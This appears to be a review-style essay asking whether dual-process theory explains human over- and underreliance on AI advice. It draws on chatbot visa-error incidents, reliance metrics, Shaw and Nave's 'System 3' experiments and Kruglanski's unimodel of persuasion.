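# Is dual-process psychology the right lens for human reliance on AI?

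## What it means to rely on an AI, and what a theory of reliance must explain

Reliance on artificial intelligence means acting on an AI system's output, by taking its answer, following its recommendation or letting its decision stand. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study it because people often follow AI systems that are wrong and sometimes overrule ones that are right. Many of these researchers explain the mistakes with dual-process theory, the view that judgment comes from two different kinds of process, one intuitive and one deliberate. They argue that people accept a wrong answer intuitively and never correct it by deliberating. Other psychologists doubt this explanation. The disagreement matters for design, because a designer who blames hasty thinking will try to slow users down, while one who blames poor information about the AI, or the effort of checking its output,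 will try something else.

In early 2025, ChatGPT wrongly told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist travelling to Chile, that he didn't need a visa. He got stuck at an airport in Chile and missed his conference, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it should be treated with some care. But Matt Thistlethwaite, Australia's assistant minister for foreign affairs, described what is evidently the same incident in a radio interview, which his department published as DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026).

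Pollard may have believed the answer with hardly any thought because it was fluent and felt right. He may instead have been following a rule that had served him well, such as "ChatGPT usually gets this sort of thing right", and the rule failed this time. Or he may have judged, more or less consciously, that checking elsewhere was not worth the effort.

In hindsight, the refusal to check looks hard to defend. Thistlethwaite said it would have taken "a couple of clicks" on the government's travel advice site, which is very little trouble compared with a ruined trip. But checking is that easy only for someone who knows where to look and suspects there is something to find.

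Laziness also has problems as an explanation. A few months later Mery Caldass missed a flight to Puerto Rico, where she had planned to see a concert. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* quotes her saying in a viral video that she always does a lot of research, but that this time she had asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa and the answer was no. She and her boyfriend lacked an ESTA, the electronic authorisation that many visitors to United States territory need. Her account does not fit habitual carelessness, though she may have been careless that day or overstated how much research she usually does. The chatbot's answer was arguably correct if taken literally, since an ESTA is not a visa, but she needed to know whether she could board the plane.

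Any of these explanations could explain why a person accepted a single AI mistake. Telling them apart requires definitions, and then evidence about many decisions by many people.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a clerk may distrust software that their employer requires them to use. A person can also trust a chatbot and never act on anything it produces. When Caldass said after her missed flight that she no longer trusted ChatGPT, she was describing her attitude, which doesn't establish whether she consulted it before her next trip.

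The distinction matters because attitudes are easy to collect. Twenty of the 22 experiments also gathered self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. Stated intentions have the same weakness. Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice service, reports that 82% of the young travellers in its research were likely to cross-check travel information from an AI, and Pollard might well have said the same.

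The meaning of "trust in AI" varies between fields. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, uses the term for the behaviour of relying on AI under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. Economists rarely observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people do, such as taking advice, handing over a decision or disclosing data. This inference is risky because people also disclose data for discounts and follow advice when ordered to.

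### Four outcomes, and why agreement is a poor measure

Once reliance is a behaviour, researchers can score it. The AI's advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Many researchers use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis take their definition from Schemmer and colleagues, who define it as the ability to tell the two apart and act on the difference. Someone who follows all advice will follow every piece of correct advice without having this ability.

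The simplest statistic to collect is the share of cases in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI, but it cannot be used to detect overreliance. To see why, suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. Anyone who rejects wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gets the right answer.

| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct final answers |
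|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Carla | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

Ana and Ben have the same agreement rate, but Ana follows none of the 20 wrong answers and Ben follows 16. Ben takes the advice four times in five whether it is right or wrong. Knowing the AI's accuracy as well as the agreement rate helps only a little. If a person follows *F* pieces of advice out of *N*, and *R* of the *N* are right, the number of wrong ones followed is at least *F* − *R* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *F* and *N* − *R*. For Ana and Ben, that number could be anything from 0 to all 20.

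Carla overrelies on all 20 of the wrong answers, more than Ben does, so a count of overreliance alone would rank her last. Yet she ends up with 12 more correct answers than he does, because his scattered resistance leads him to reject good advice. Her method also takes no effort.

Real data have the same structure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In their first experiment, 238 participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants who consulted it followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they discriminated, but weakly. Pooling the two figures gives an agreement rate of roughly 86%, which Shaw and Nave do not report. Someone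 who saw only that rate could not tell that participants had discriminated at all.

How much harm the same behaviour does depends on how often the AI fails. In the experiment, it failed on about half the puzzles. If it failed on one in twenty and people kept the same habits, they would follow wrong advice on about 4% of questions and reject right advice on about 7%, making underreliance the more common mistake. People might change their habits with a better AI, but a high rate of following wrong answers in a laboratory still does not measure how badly people use AI outside it.

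Another problem is that a person may have agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. If Pollard already believed that Australians could enter Chile freely, ChatGPT's reply confirmed his error but did not cause it. Most experimenters deal with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then revise; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a procedure. The researcher can then count how often people drop a wrong first answer for right advice and how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice, leaving out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The procedure is sensible but artificial. People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, and a person who has just committed to an answer may treat the advice differently.

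All of these measures judge a decision by its outcome, so a person can overrely without being at fault. Someone who always follows a source that is right 999 times in 1,000 will overrely once, and may have done nothing foolish. Irlenbusch prefers to judge people by the evidence they had. By that standard, they overrely when they follow an AI despite evidence that it is unreliable, and underrely when they reject a useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse AI on principle, out of concern for agency or dignity, and that this need not be irrational. The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same decision, and much of the argument over human reliance on AI is about which one to apply.

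### Heuristics and the two systems

A rule like "ChatGPT usually gets this right" is usually called a heuristic, which is a rule that ignores part of the available information. A tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using a heuristic, since she ignores the menu, the prices and the reviews. Many writers also build a judgment about accuracy into the definition. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), for instance, defines heuristics as fast, automatic decision rules that trade accuracy for efficiency. This definition assumes that heuristics reduce accuracy, which could instead be tested case by case.

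The same paper assigns heuristics to System 1, the fast and intuitive half of dual-process theory, and slower deliberation to System 2. Most adults know the answer to 2 + 2 immediately but have to work out 17 × 24. In the standard picture, System 1 supplies a quick answer to nearly everything, and System 2 can check and replace that answer, but checking takes effort, so people often skip it. On this account, people accept a chatbot's fluent reply because nothing about it prompts them to check.

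William James distinguished associative thought from true reasoning in the nineteenth century, long before the two kinds of thinking had their current labels. The modern line of work began in the 1970s, when Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed one of the first explicit dual-process accounts of reasoning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts. In the 1980s Evans developed a heuristic-analytic theory, in which a heuristic process first selects what to attend to and an analytic process then reasons about what was selected. Under this theory, a person can deliberate carefully and still go wrong because the heuristic process didn't select the relevant fact.

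Social psychologists were meanwhile building similar models of persuasion. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 model, people weigh the arguments in a message when they have the motivation and ability, and otherwise use shortcuts. Shelly Chaiken's model allowed for stored rules such as "experts are always right". Of the dual-process theories, these models are probably the closest to the problem of AI advice, because they explain how people come to accept claims that someone else has made.

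Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the neutral names System 1 and System 2 in 2000. Daniel Kahneman popularised them in 2011 with *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which had sold more than a million copies by the next year. Some of the studies in that book later failed to replicate, notably those on priming (the influence of incidental cues on behaviour), and Kahneman conceded that he had put too much faith in underpowered studies. The distinction between two systems does not depend on the priming studies, but it has its own critics. Shaw and Nave, who extend the theory by counting the AI as a "System 3", cite several of them and call the distinction simplistic, but still build on it.

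Two of the critics they cite, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, wrote together in 2011 and represent the two main rivals to the dual-process view.

In Kruglanski's unimodel, people apply if-then rules to evidence in both intuitive and deliberate judgments, which differ only in degree. On this view, Pollard used a rule like "if ChatGPT gives an answer, the answer is correct", and a theory of reliance must explain why he believed that rule and whether he had the attention and motivation to find a better one.

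Gigerenzer's programme of ecological rationality treats a simple rule as good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it, and judges the rule by its results. On this view, whether Pollard's rule was bad depends on how often chatbots are right about visas, which we can't tell from a single failure.

### Three tests

Supporters of each view can tell a plausible story about Pollard after the event. Three tests are more demanding.

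A good theory of reliance should predict which people will accept which AI answers, and under what conditions, because anyone can label an accepted mistake "System 1" afterward. To choose between theories, we need cases where their predictions differ, and some findings don't provide one. For example, Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely on AI less when a correct answer matters a lot to them, as with an email to a boss, than when it matters little, as with judging the mood of a tweet. A dual-process theorist will attribute this to more deliberation, a unimodel theorist to greater motivation to look for evidence, and an economist to checking being worth the effort.

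A theory of reliance should also distinguish mistaken reliance from reliance that sensibly saves effort. Carla accepts every answer and does fairly well. If checking each one took her ten minutes, accepting them all might be her best policy. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that what they call cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal where the AI is statistically superior. A theory therefore needs a standard for when accepting an answer without checking it is a mistake, and that standard has to apply before anyone knows whether the answer was right.

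Finally, a theory of reliance should lead to remedies that work. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the conditions under study improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and made no clear difference in six. In Pollard's case, a dual-process theorist would probably want an interface that makes the traveller stop and think before accepting the answer. Someone who holds the unimodel would give him evidence about how often chatbots get entry rules wrong. Gigerenzer's followers might put a link to the official visa page inside the answer, so that even a traveller who follows a very simple rule finds the correct requirements. These proposals also differ in how much time they take from users. A pause before every answer delays everyone, including the great majority whose answer was right.

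## The dual-process view and its extension to AI

The idea that Pollard should have stopped to think comes from a theory that psychologists developed for reasoning puzzles, long before people asked chatbots for advice. Two of the theory's leading defenders, Evans and Stanovich (2013), reject its popular version, in which a fast System 1 makes the mistakes and a slow System 2 corrects them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, they agree with their critics that psychologists had given the distinction too many names and features. They also replace the labels System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2, because intuition draws on many systems in the brain rather than one.

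### What separates the two types

Evans and Stanovich define a Type 1 process by its autonomy. It runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to, and it needs very little working memory, the limited capacity people use to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Someone who sees a friend's face can't help recognising it. A Type 2 process needs working memory and involves what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. A traveller who thinks "suppose the chatbot is wrong, what happens at the check-in desk?" is decoupling, since she has to imagine needing a visa while still believing that she doesn't.

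The other features on the familiar list are correlates and not part of the definition. Type 1 processes are usually fast and easy, and they produce more errors than Type 2 processes on laboratory puzzles, but a person can also do Type 2 thinking quickly and carelessly. Intuition can also be right. A skill practised until it is automatic runs as a Type 1 process, which is how an experienced driver brakes in time. Evans and Stanovich write that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about theories like theirs is that intuition causes all bad thinking and reflection always leads to correct answers.

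Intuition errs more often in some environments than in others. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have had plenty of practice using, and nobody is adjusting their behaviour to exploit those who rely on them. A hostile environment lacks such cues or contains someone who arranges the cues to their own advantage, as supermarkets do when they design their floor space to raise revenue. Chatbots may create a mildly hostile environment without anyone intending it. A fluent, well-organised answer from a person is some evidence that the person knows the subject, but a chatbot often writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

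The strict definition is harder to apply to AI advice than the popular one. If someone accepts a chatbot's wrong answer within two seconds, neither the speed nor the error shows that a Type 1 process was responsible. A researcher would need evidence about working memory, for example by testing whether people accept the advice as readily when they have to remember a string of digits while reading it as when they don't.

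### Default intervention

In the version of the theory that Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman share, intuition comes first and deliberation may follow. The usual illustration is a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once. This is the default answer, and it becomes their response unless something interrupts. It arrives with some feeling of rightness. The stronger that feeling, the less time people spend rethinking the answer and the less often they change it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

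If Type 2 thinking does intervene, it can endorse the default answer or override it. Someone who checks will find that a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, which is too much. She then needs another answer. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

People can go wrong at more than one point in this sequence. One person is so sure of "10 cents" that he never checks it, while another sees that it can't be right but lacks the algebra to correct it. Evans and Stanovich therefore expect overriding an intuition to depend on cognitive ability, the disposition to question intuitions, and the feeling of rightness. They expect people to keep the default answer most of the time, because working memory is scarce and has to be saved for tasks that are new, difficult and important to them. Psychologists call people "cognitive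 misers" for this, though nobody could reflect on everything.

Part of the evidence for the dual-process view comes from arguments in which logic conflicts with common knowledge. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as that some addictive things are not cigarettes. They accepted only 10% of arguments of the same form with unbelievable conclusions, such as that some millionaires are not rich. When later experimenters hurried participants or gave them something else to hold in memory, belief swayed them more and logic less. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these handicaps had merely made the task harder, people would have guessed at random, but instead they made one particular kind of error. However, De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that critical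 assumptions of dual-process models are poorly conceived.

### From puzzles to AI advice

To get from the bat and the ball to Pollard, researchers put the AI's answer in the place of the intuitive one. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI gives its user a ready answer, usually a fluent one.
2. Accepting the answer takes much less effort than checking it or working one out.
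3. People avoid mental effort unless something prompts them to make it.
4. So users mostly accept the AI's answer without deliberating.
5. Users who do deliberate about a wrong answer often notice that it is wrong.
6. So the AI's errors pass unless something triggers deliberation, and designers can reduce overreliance by triggering it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for most uses of a chatbot. The third is plausible but ambiguous, because people avoid effort both when they never think of checking and when they think of it but decide it isn't worth the trouble. Default intervention describes the first case well, but in the second the person has already deliberated, if only briefly, about whether to check.

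The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. The premise is reasonable for the bat-and-ball puzzle, which contains everything one needs to expose the mistake. But Pollard could not have discovered just by thinking that Australians need a visa for Chile. More thinking would have helped him only if it led him to look up the entry rules.

An AI's answer also differs from an intuition because getting it takes working memory, both to type the question and to read the reply. By the strict definition, a person who takes advice from a chatbot is therefore already doing some Type 2 thinking. The Type 1 part may be the feeling that a fluent paragraph is right. That hypothesis is sensible, but researchers can't confirm it just by showing that people accept wrong answers.

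*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin et al., 2026) applies the argument to software engineers. The researchers watched four engineers at a large company in the Philippines use a coding agent, an AI that plans, writes and runs code with little supervision, to create a script that copies data between Excel files. Most of the engineers read the agent's plan with some care but paid less attention once it started work, and two looked around the room. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. The paper links this to System 1 shortcuts and recommends cognitive forcing, interface features that make users think before they accept an AI's output.

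Catalan and colleagues present their study of four people as formative, and a sample that small can't establish much. A larger one would not settle the interpretation, because nobody wrote the script by hand for comparison, and programmers may well forget how many functions they wrote themselves. The engineers also checked whether the Excel file came out right, and when one of them found inconsistencies, he gave the agent clearer instructions until it did. That check takes little effort and can show whether a script works, but it is a poor test of safety, since malicious code can still produce a correct file. Catalan and colleagues describe the engineers as favouring the lowest-effort checks that would confirm the task was complete, which sounds at least as much like a decision to save effort as like intuition.

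*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) extends the argument from individuals to teams. Programmers who adopt AI-written code with little scrutiny accumulate cognitive debt, the paper's term for a loss of shared understanding of their own software. They may not notice, because using the AI also makes them more confident. But in the paper's account, a team can also take on this debt deliberately, giving up some understanding to work faster. Such a team has used Type 2 thinking to decide not to scrutinize the code, so prompting it to deliberate more might not change its decision.

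### AI as a third system

The paper on cognitive debt takes its psychology from Shaw and Nave, who think dual-process theory cannot simply be applied to AI because it assumes all thinking happens inside the head. Their Tri-System Theory, set out in January 2026, adds AI as System 3. They define System 3 as external (it runs on machines outside the brain), automated, data-driven and dynamic (it responds to the user in real time).

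The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer. Intuition and deliberation work much as they do in default intervention. In cognitive offloading, a person strategically delegates part of a task and keeps thinking, as an accountant does with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer as her own judgment with almost no thought. Shaw and Nave also allow for an "autopilot" route, in which she doesn't engage with the question at all, and for mixed routes, such as checking the answer and then adopting it. If Pollard had asked ChatGPT where Chile publishes its entry rules and then read them, he would have been offloading. Going to the airport relying on "no visa needed" looks more like surrender.

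Other researchers soon took up the distinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) bases it on whether the AI's output supports the user's judgment or replaces it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes a rival proposal to call AI "System 0", because it filters and frames what people see before they consciously think about it, as recommendation algorithms do. The paper acknowledges that System 0 still lacks direct empirical validation.

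It isn't obvious that three systems explain more than two. Systems 1 and 2 are kinds of thinking that a person does, while System 3 is a machine that the person consults. A traveller with a well-informed friend also has access to quick, interactive reasoning outside her own head, but nobody calls the friend a separate system. Nave answers, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of his business school, that the mere existence of the AI changes how people use intuition and deliberation. That may well be true, but a dual-process theorist can agree and treat the AI's answer as one more input that people accept intuitively or examine deliberately. The main predictions don't distinguish the theories either. Shaw and Nave predict that people will consult AI often and that their accuracy will rise and fall with the AI's, but almost any theory on which people take advice would predict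 the same.

### Shaw and Nave's first experiment

Shaw and Nave tested these predictions on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?*, gave the three original items to Canadian students, who had no AI to help them, and counted the answers of 372 who had not seen the items before.

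| Question | Right answer | Tempting answer | Gave the right answer | Gave the tempting answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the ball cost? | 5 cents | 10 cents | 30.3% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 30.3% | 58.4% | 11.3% |
| A patch of lily pads doubles daily and fills a lake in 48 days. When did it fill half? | 47 days | 24 days | 43.2% | 40.8% | 16.1% |

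In Study 1, Shaw and Nave used seven items of this kind, adapted from a reworded version of the test. They recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone. The other 238 had access to the chatbot that was secretly right or wrong at random. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave a short rationale with each answer. Participants typed their own final answers.

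| | Correct final answers | Followed the chatbot, if they consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | n/a |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the items, but the accuracy figures cover all items. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. Because the chatbot's answers were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that they caused the difference.

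Participants also rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. Those with the chatbot averaged 77.0 and those without it 65.3, a difference of 11.7 points, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had faced more faulty items. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since accuracy averaged roughly 51% across the two chatbot rows, about 5 points higher than for people working alone. If the confidence scale is comparable with percentages of correct answers, which is debatable, confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

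Differences between participants give mixed support to the dual-process explanation, which would lead us to expect that people who enjoy effortful thinking resist wrong advice. In Study 1, these people consulted the chatbot less and did better on the faulty items, but among participants who had consulted it, this trait did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice. It did predict resistance when Shaw and Nave pooled this experiment with two later ones. In both analyses, higher trust in AI clearly predicted following more of the wrong answers. A dual-process theorist can say that trust makes people feel less need to check, but the same pattern would appear if people were simply acting on different beliefs about how reliable chatbots are.

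### How much of this was surrender?

Shaw and Nave call the swing in accuracy the behavioural signature of cognitive surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that many people give without help. Suppose three participants all type "10 cents" after the chatbot has given that answer. Dev had already thought of 10 cents and took the chatbot's answer as confirmation. Elena had no idea and accepted the chatbot's answer. Farid had worked out 5 cents but abandoned it for the chatbot's answer. Farid surrendered, and Elena probably did too. Dev made the ordinary mistake that the test invites, and he would have made it without the chatbot.

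Shaw and Nave don't estimate how common such cases were, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all items, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the faulty ones. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, the loss on the items where they did was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of every 100 times that people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it about 80 times and, on balance, lost about 27 right answers by doing so. In the other 53 or so cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway. They would usually have given the same wrong answer if they resembled Pennycook and colleagues' students, for whom the tempting answers made up about 84% of all errors.

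On this estimate, the advice caused the error in about a third of the cases in which people followed faulty advice. That is still a lot of errors, and by the same arithmetic correct advice gained people about 46 correct answers per 100 consultations, so the chatbot plainly changed what people answered. But even some of the 27 may have started out like Dev. A person whose first thought is 10 cents, and who would have caught the mistake if he were working alone, may stop checking once the chatbot agrees with him. Default intervention explains this, since agreement should strengthen the feeling of rightness. The AI would then be reinforcing an intuition rather than overriding one, and no third system is needed to explain that.

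Shaw and Nave's count doesn't separate these cases. They pool every occasion in their three experiments when someone consulted a faulty chatbot. They class 73.2% as surrender, because the person followed the chatbot, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person overrode it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, the person overrode it but still answered incorrectly. This scoring fits poorly with their definitions, which concern how people think rather than what they answer. They count someone who studied the chatbot's reasoning carefully but missed the flaw as having surrendered, and someone who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle alone as offloading, although she delegated nothing.

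A cleaner test would use wrong answers that hardly anyone reaches unaided, such as 20 minutes for the widgets. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes close to this with a different task. Participants were asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer. The chatbot was almost always wrong on these questions. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. These questions have no built-in tempting answer, so it is much harder to argue that participants would have given the chatbot's answers anyway.

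Sensible delegation to a tool believed to be reliable could still explain part of the result, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the tool was unreliable. Participants presumably judged the chatbot by their experience of chatbots in general, which are right far more often than this one was. In the first two experiments, a wrong answer also carried no greater penalty than declining, so even a doubtful suggestion was worth entering. The lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation, since access to the chatbot still greatly reduced declining in later experiments that fined people for errors. But a participant with good reason to expect useful answers could have sensibly risked the fine.

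Psychologists also disagree about why people give wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test when no AI is involved. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 undergraduates on the three original items. If people fall for the tempting answers because they don't bother to think, those answers should come faster than the right ones. The researchers did not find this difference on two of the three items, and time spent was only weakly related to accuracy overall. They suggest that some people try hard but lack the numerical skill, and that others spend their time justifying their first answer. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor performance may result from rational processes.

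The test seems to measure reflection to some extent. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, by Meyer, Attali and colleagues, reports a joint study by researchers with opposing views, including Frederick and Kahneman. They compared an eight-item version of the test with eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answers. The reflection test had greater predictive validity, and they attributed the advantage to reflection itself. Still, a participant who can't do the algebra is unlikely to catch a chatbot's mistake however long she reflects, and following the chatbot may be the best thing she can do.

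Shaw and Nave might not disagree, since they concede that surrender can be optimal. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw goes a little further and says that turning off thought can be good in many cases. He would not want it in education or health care, and he says the next question to study is when surrender is adaptive. Until someone answers that question, a designer who learns that a user has surrendered won't know whether to interrupt her. The chatbot in Study 1 was wrong about half the time, but few participants can have expected ChatGPT to fail that often on a short arithmetic puzzle. It was reasonable to assume that it would usually be right, and participants who acted on that assumption lost marks.

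## The unimodel: all judgment as the use of if-then rules

In Arie Kruglanski's unimodel, people reach every judgment by combining a rule they already believe with evidence that the rule applies. Kruglanski would say that Shaw and Nave's participants were using a rule when they assumed that ChatGPT would get a short arithmetic puzzle right. He first developed the idea for persuasion, to challenge the two-route models of Petty and Cacioppo and of Chaiken, in which weighing an argument and trusting an expert are different kinds of process.

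Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, imagine an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, who argues for a ban on freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. Suppose Grace and Hugo both hear him and come to agree. Grace cares about the ozone layer, while Hugo has no opinion about it but believes experts.

| | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | If something thins the ozone layer, governments should ban it | If an expert offers an opinion, it is valid |
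| **Evidence** | Freon thins the ozone layer | Dr. Smith is an expert |
| **Conclusion** | Governments should ban freon | Dr. Smith is right about freon |

A two-route theorist would say that Grace weighed an argument and Hugo took a shortcut. Kruglanski and Thompson see two inferences of the same form that differ only in content. Grace and Hugo also differ less than it seems, because Grace can't measure the ozone layer and probably takes Smith's word for what freon does to it. Similarly, people who read a chatbot's explanation before accepting its answer are often still taking the chatbot's word, because they can't check the facts in the explanation.

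A rule need not be certain. A voter might believe that a candidate with no political experience has only a 15% chance of making a good president. Kruglanski, Erb and colleagues (2003), in *A parametric unimodel of human judgment*, add that people hold their rules with different degrees of belief, and that a rule comes to mind more easily at some moments than at others. They want to explain "the idiot's choice and the scientist's assessment of this behavior" in the same terms. So Pollard only had to think ChatGPT was likely enough to be right about visas, not that it was infallible.

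### The same rule, fast or slow

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, extend the theory from persuasion to judgment in general. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments can even use the same rule. A baseball outfielder catches a high ball by keeping his eyes on it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of his gaze constant. He doesn't need to know he is doing this. Sailors learn to use the same rule deliberately to avoid collisions, changing course if another boat stays at a constant angle. Practice can also make a deliberate rule intuitive, as it does for experienced drivers.

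The rule "If the AI says so, it is correct" can also work in both ways. Suppose Ines, an accountant, spends a month checking a chatbot's tax answers against the official guidance. After finding one mistake in 200 answers, she decides to stop checking and from then on accepts its answers within seconds. She adopted the rule after more deliberation than most people give to a chatbot, though a researcher who timed her might attribute her quick acceptance to System 1. The rule could still lead her to accept wrong answers, for instance if the tax law changes and the chatbot's answers don't.

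### How people choose a rule

Most people know several rules that could settle a question, so the theory has to explain why they use one rather than another. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose two steps. First, the task and the person's memory limit which rules the person can use. When Pollard wondered whether he needed a visa, he could have used "if ChatGPT says so, it is correct" or "if the government's travel site says so, it is correct". He could have used "if a friend got in without a visa, so can I" only if he had such a friend and remembered the trip. People can find more rules by searching their memory harder, but this takes effort.

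The person's choice among these candidates then depends on how hard each rule is to apply, the person's processing potential, and the rule's perceived ecological rationality, or how well the person thinks it works in this situation. Processing potential is the attention and motivation available for the judgment. Fatigue, alcohol and competing tasks reduce attention. Motivation rises when the question matters or when the person will have to answer for the result. It also varies with personality, since some people enjoy hard thinking and others mainly want a definite answer.

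When processing potential is low, people use only rules that are easy to apply. When it is high, they also consider harder rules and choose the one they believe is most valid, which may still be the easiest. This limits what a designer can expect from making users stop and think. If Pollard already believed that ChatGPT was as good a source on visas as any, remembering the government's website might not have led him to check it.

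### Short and long evidence

Two-route theorists had strong experimental support. According to *Persuasion*, a history of the field in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, early researchers had assumed that each variable worked through a single process, and inconsistent findings multiplied until the discipline risked collapse. The two-route models brought order to these findings. In a classic experiment published by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman in 1981, argument quality mattered more to people whom the issue affected personally, while the source's expertise mattered more to everyone else.

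Kruglanski and Thompson noticed that the information about expertise in that experiment was brief and came first, while the arguments were long and came later. Perhaps the involved participants relied on the arguments simply because they were willing to work through them. Kruglanski and Thompson also reviewed 13 prominent studies from the two research programmes and judged that in every one, the cue, such as a source's expertise or likeability, was easier to process than the arguments.

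So they made the expertise hard to find. In their first experiment, about 100 students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé, then a letter by the man it described, in favour of making all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. In one version of the résumé he had worked on university curricula, and in the other on physical education for young children. Some students expected the exam to come to their own university the following year, and others thought it was only for universities in the Midwest. The students then rated the proposal on a scale from −4 to 4.

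Students who expected to take the exam rated it 0.22 on average when the author was an expert and −0.95 when he was not. For the other students, his expertise made no reliable difference. This reverses the 1981 pattern, since here it was the involved students who used the expertise. In a second experiment, all the students expected to take the exam, but half had to remember a nine-digit number while reading. The expert was reliably more persuasive only among the students who had no number to remember.

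The third experiment compared the one-page résumé with a two-sentence description of about 50 words. All the students again expected to face the exam, and the nine-digit number again distracted half of them. The table gives their average attitudes to the proposal.

| Information about the author | Reader | Inexpert author | Expert author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | Undistracted | −0.52 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
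| Two sentences | Distracted | −0.78 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| One-page résumé | Undistracted | −1.05 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| One-page résumé | Distracted | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |

Distraction did not reliably change the effect of the two-sentence description, but it removed the expert's advantage when students had to work out his expertise from the résumé. In the last row, distracted students even preferred the proposal, on average, when the inexpert author supported it. If they had simply missed the author's expertise, they should have reacted to both authors alike. The second experiment produced a smaller reversal, which was not statistically reliable. The third experiment had only about 16 students in each group, so the reversal may be due to chance. The unimodel doesn't predict it, and Kruglanski and Thompson don't explain it.

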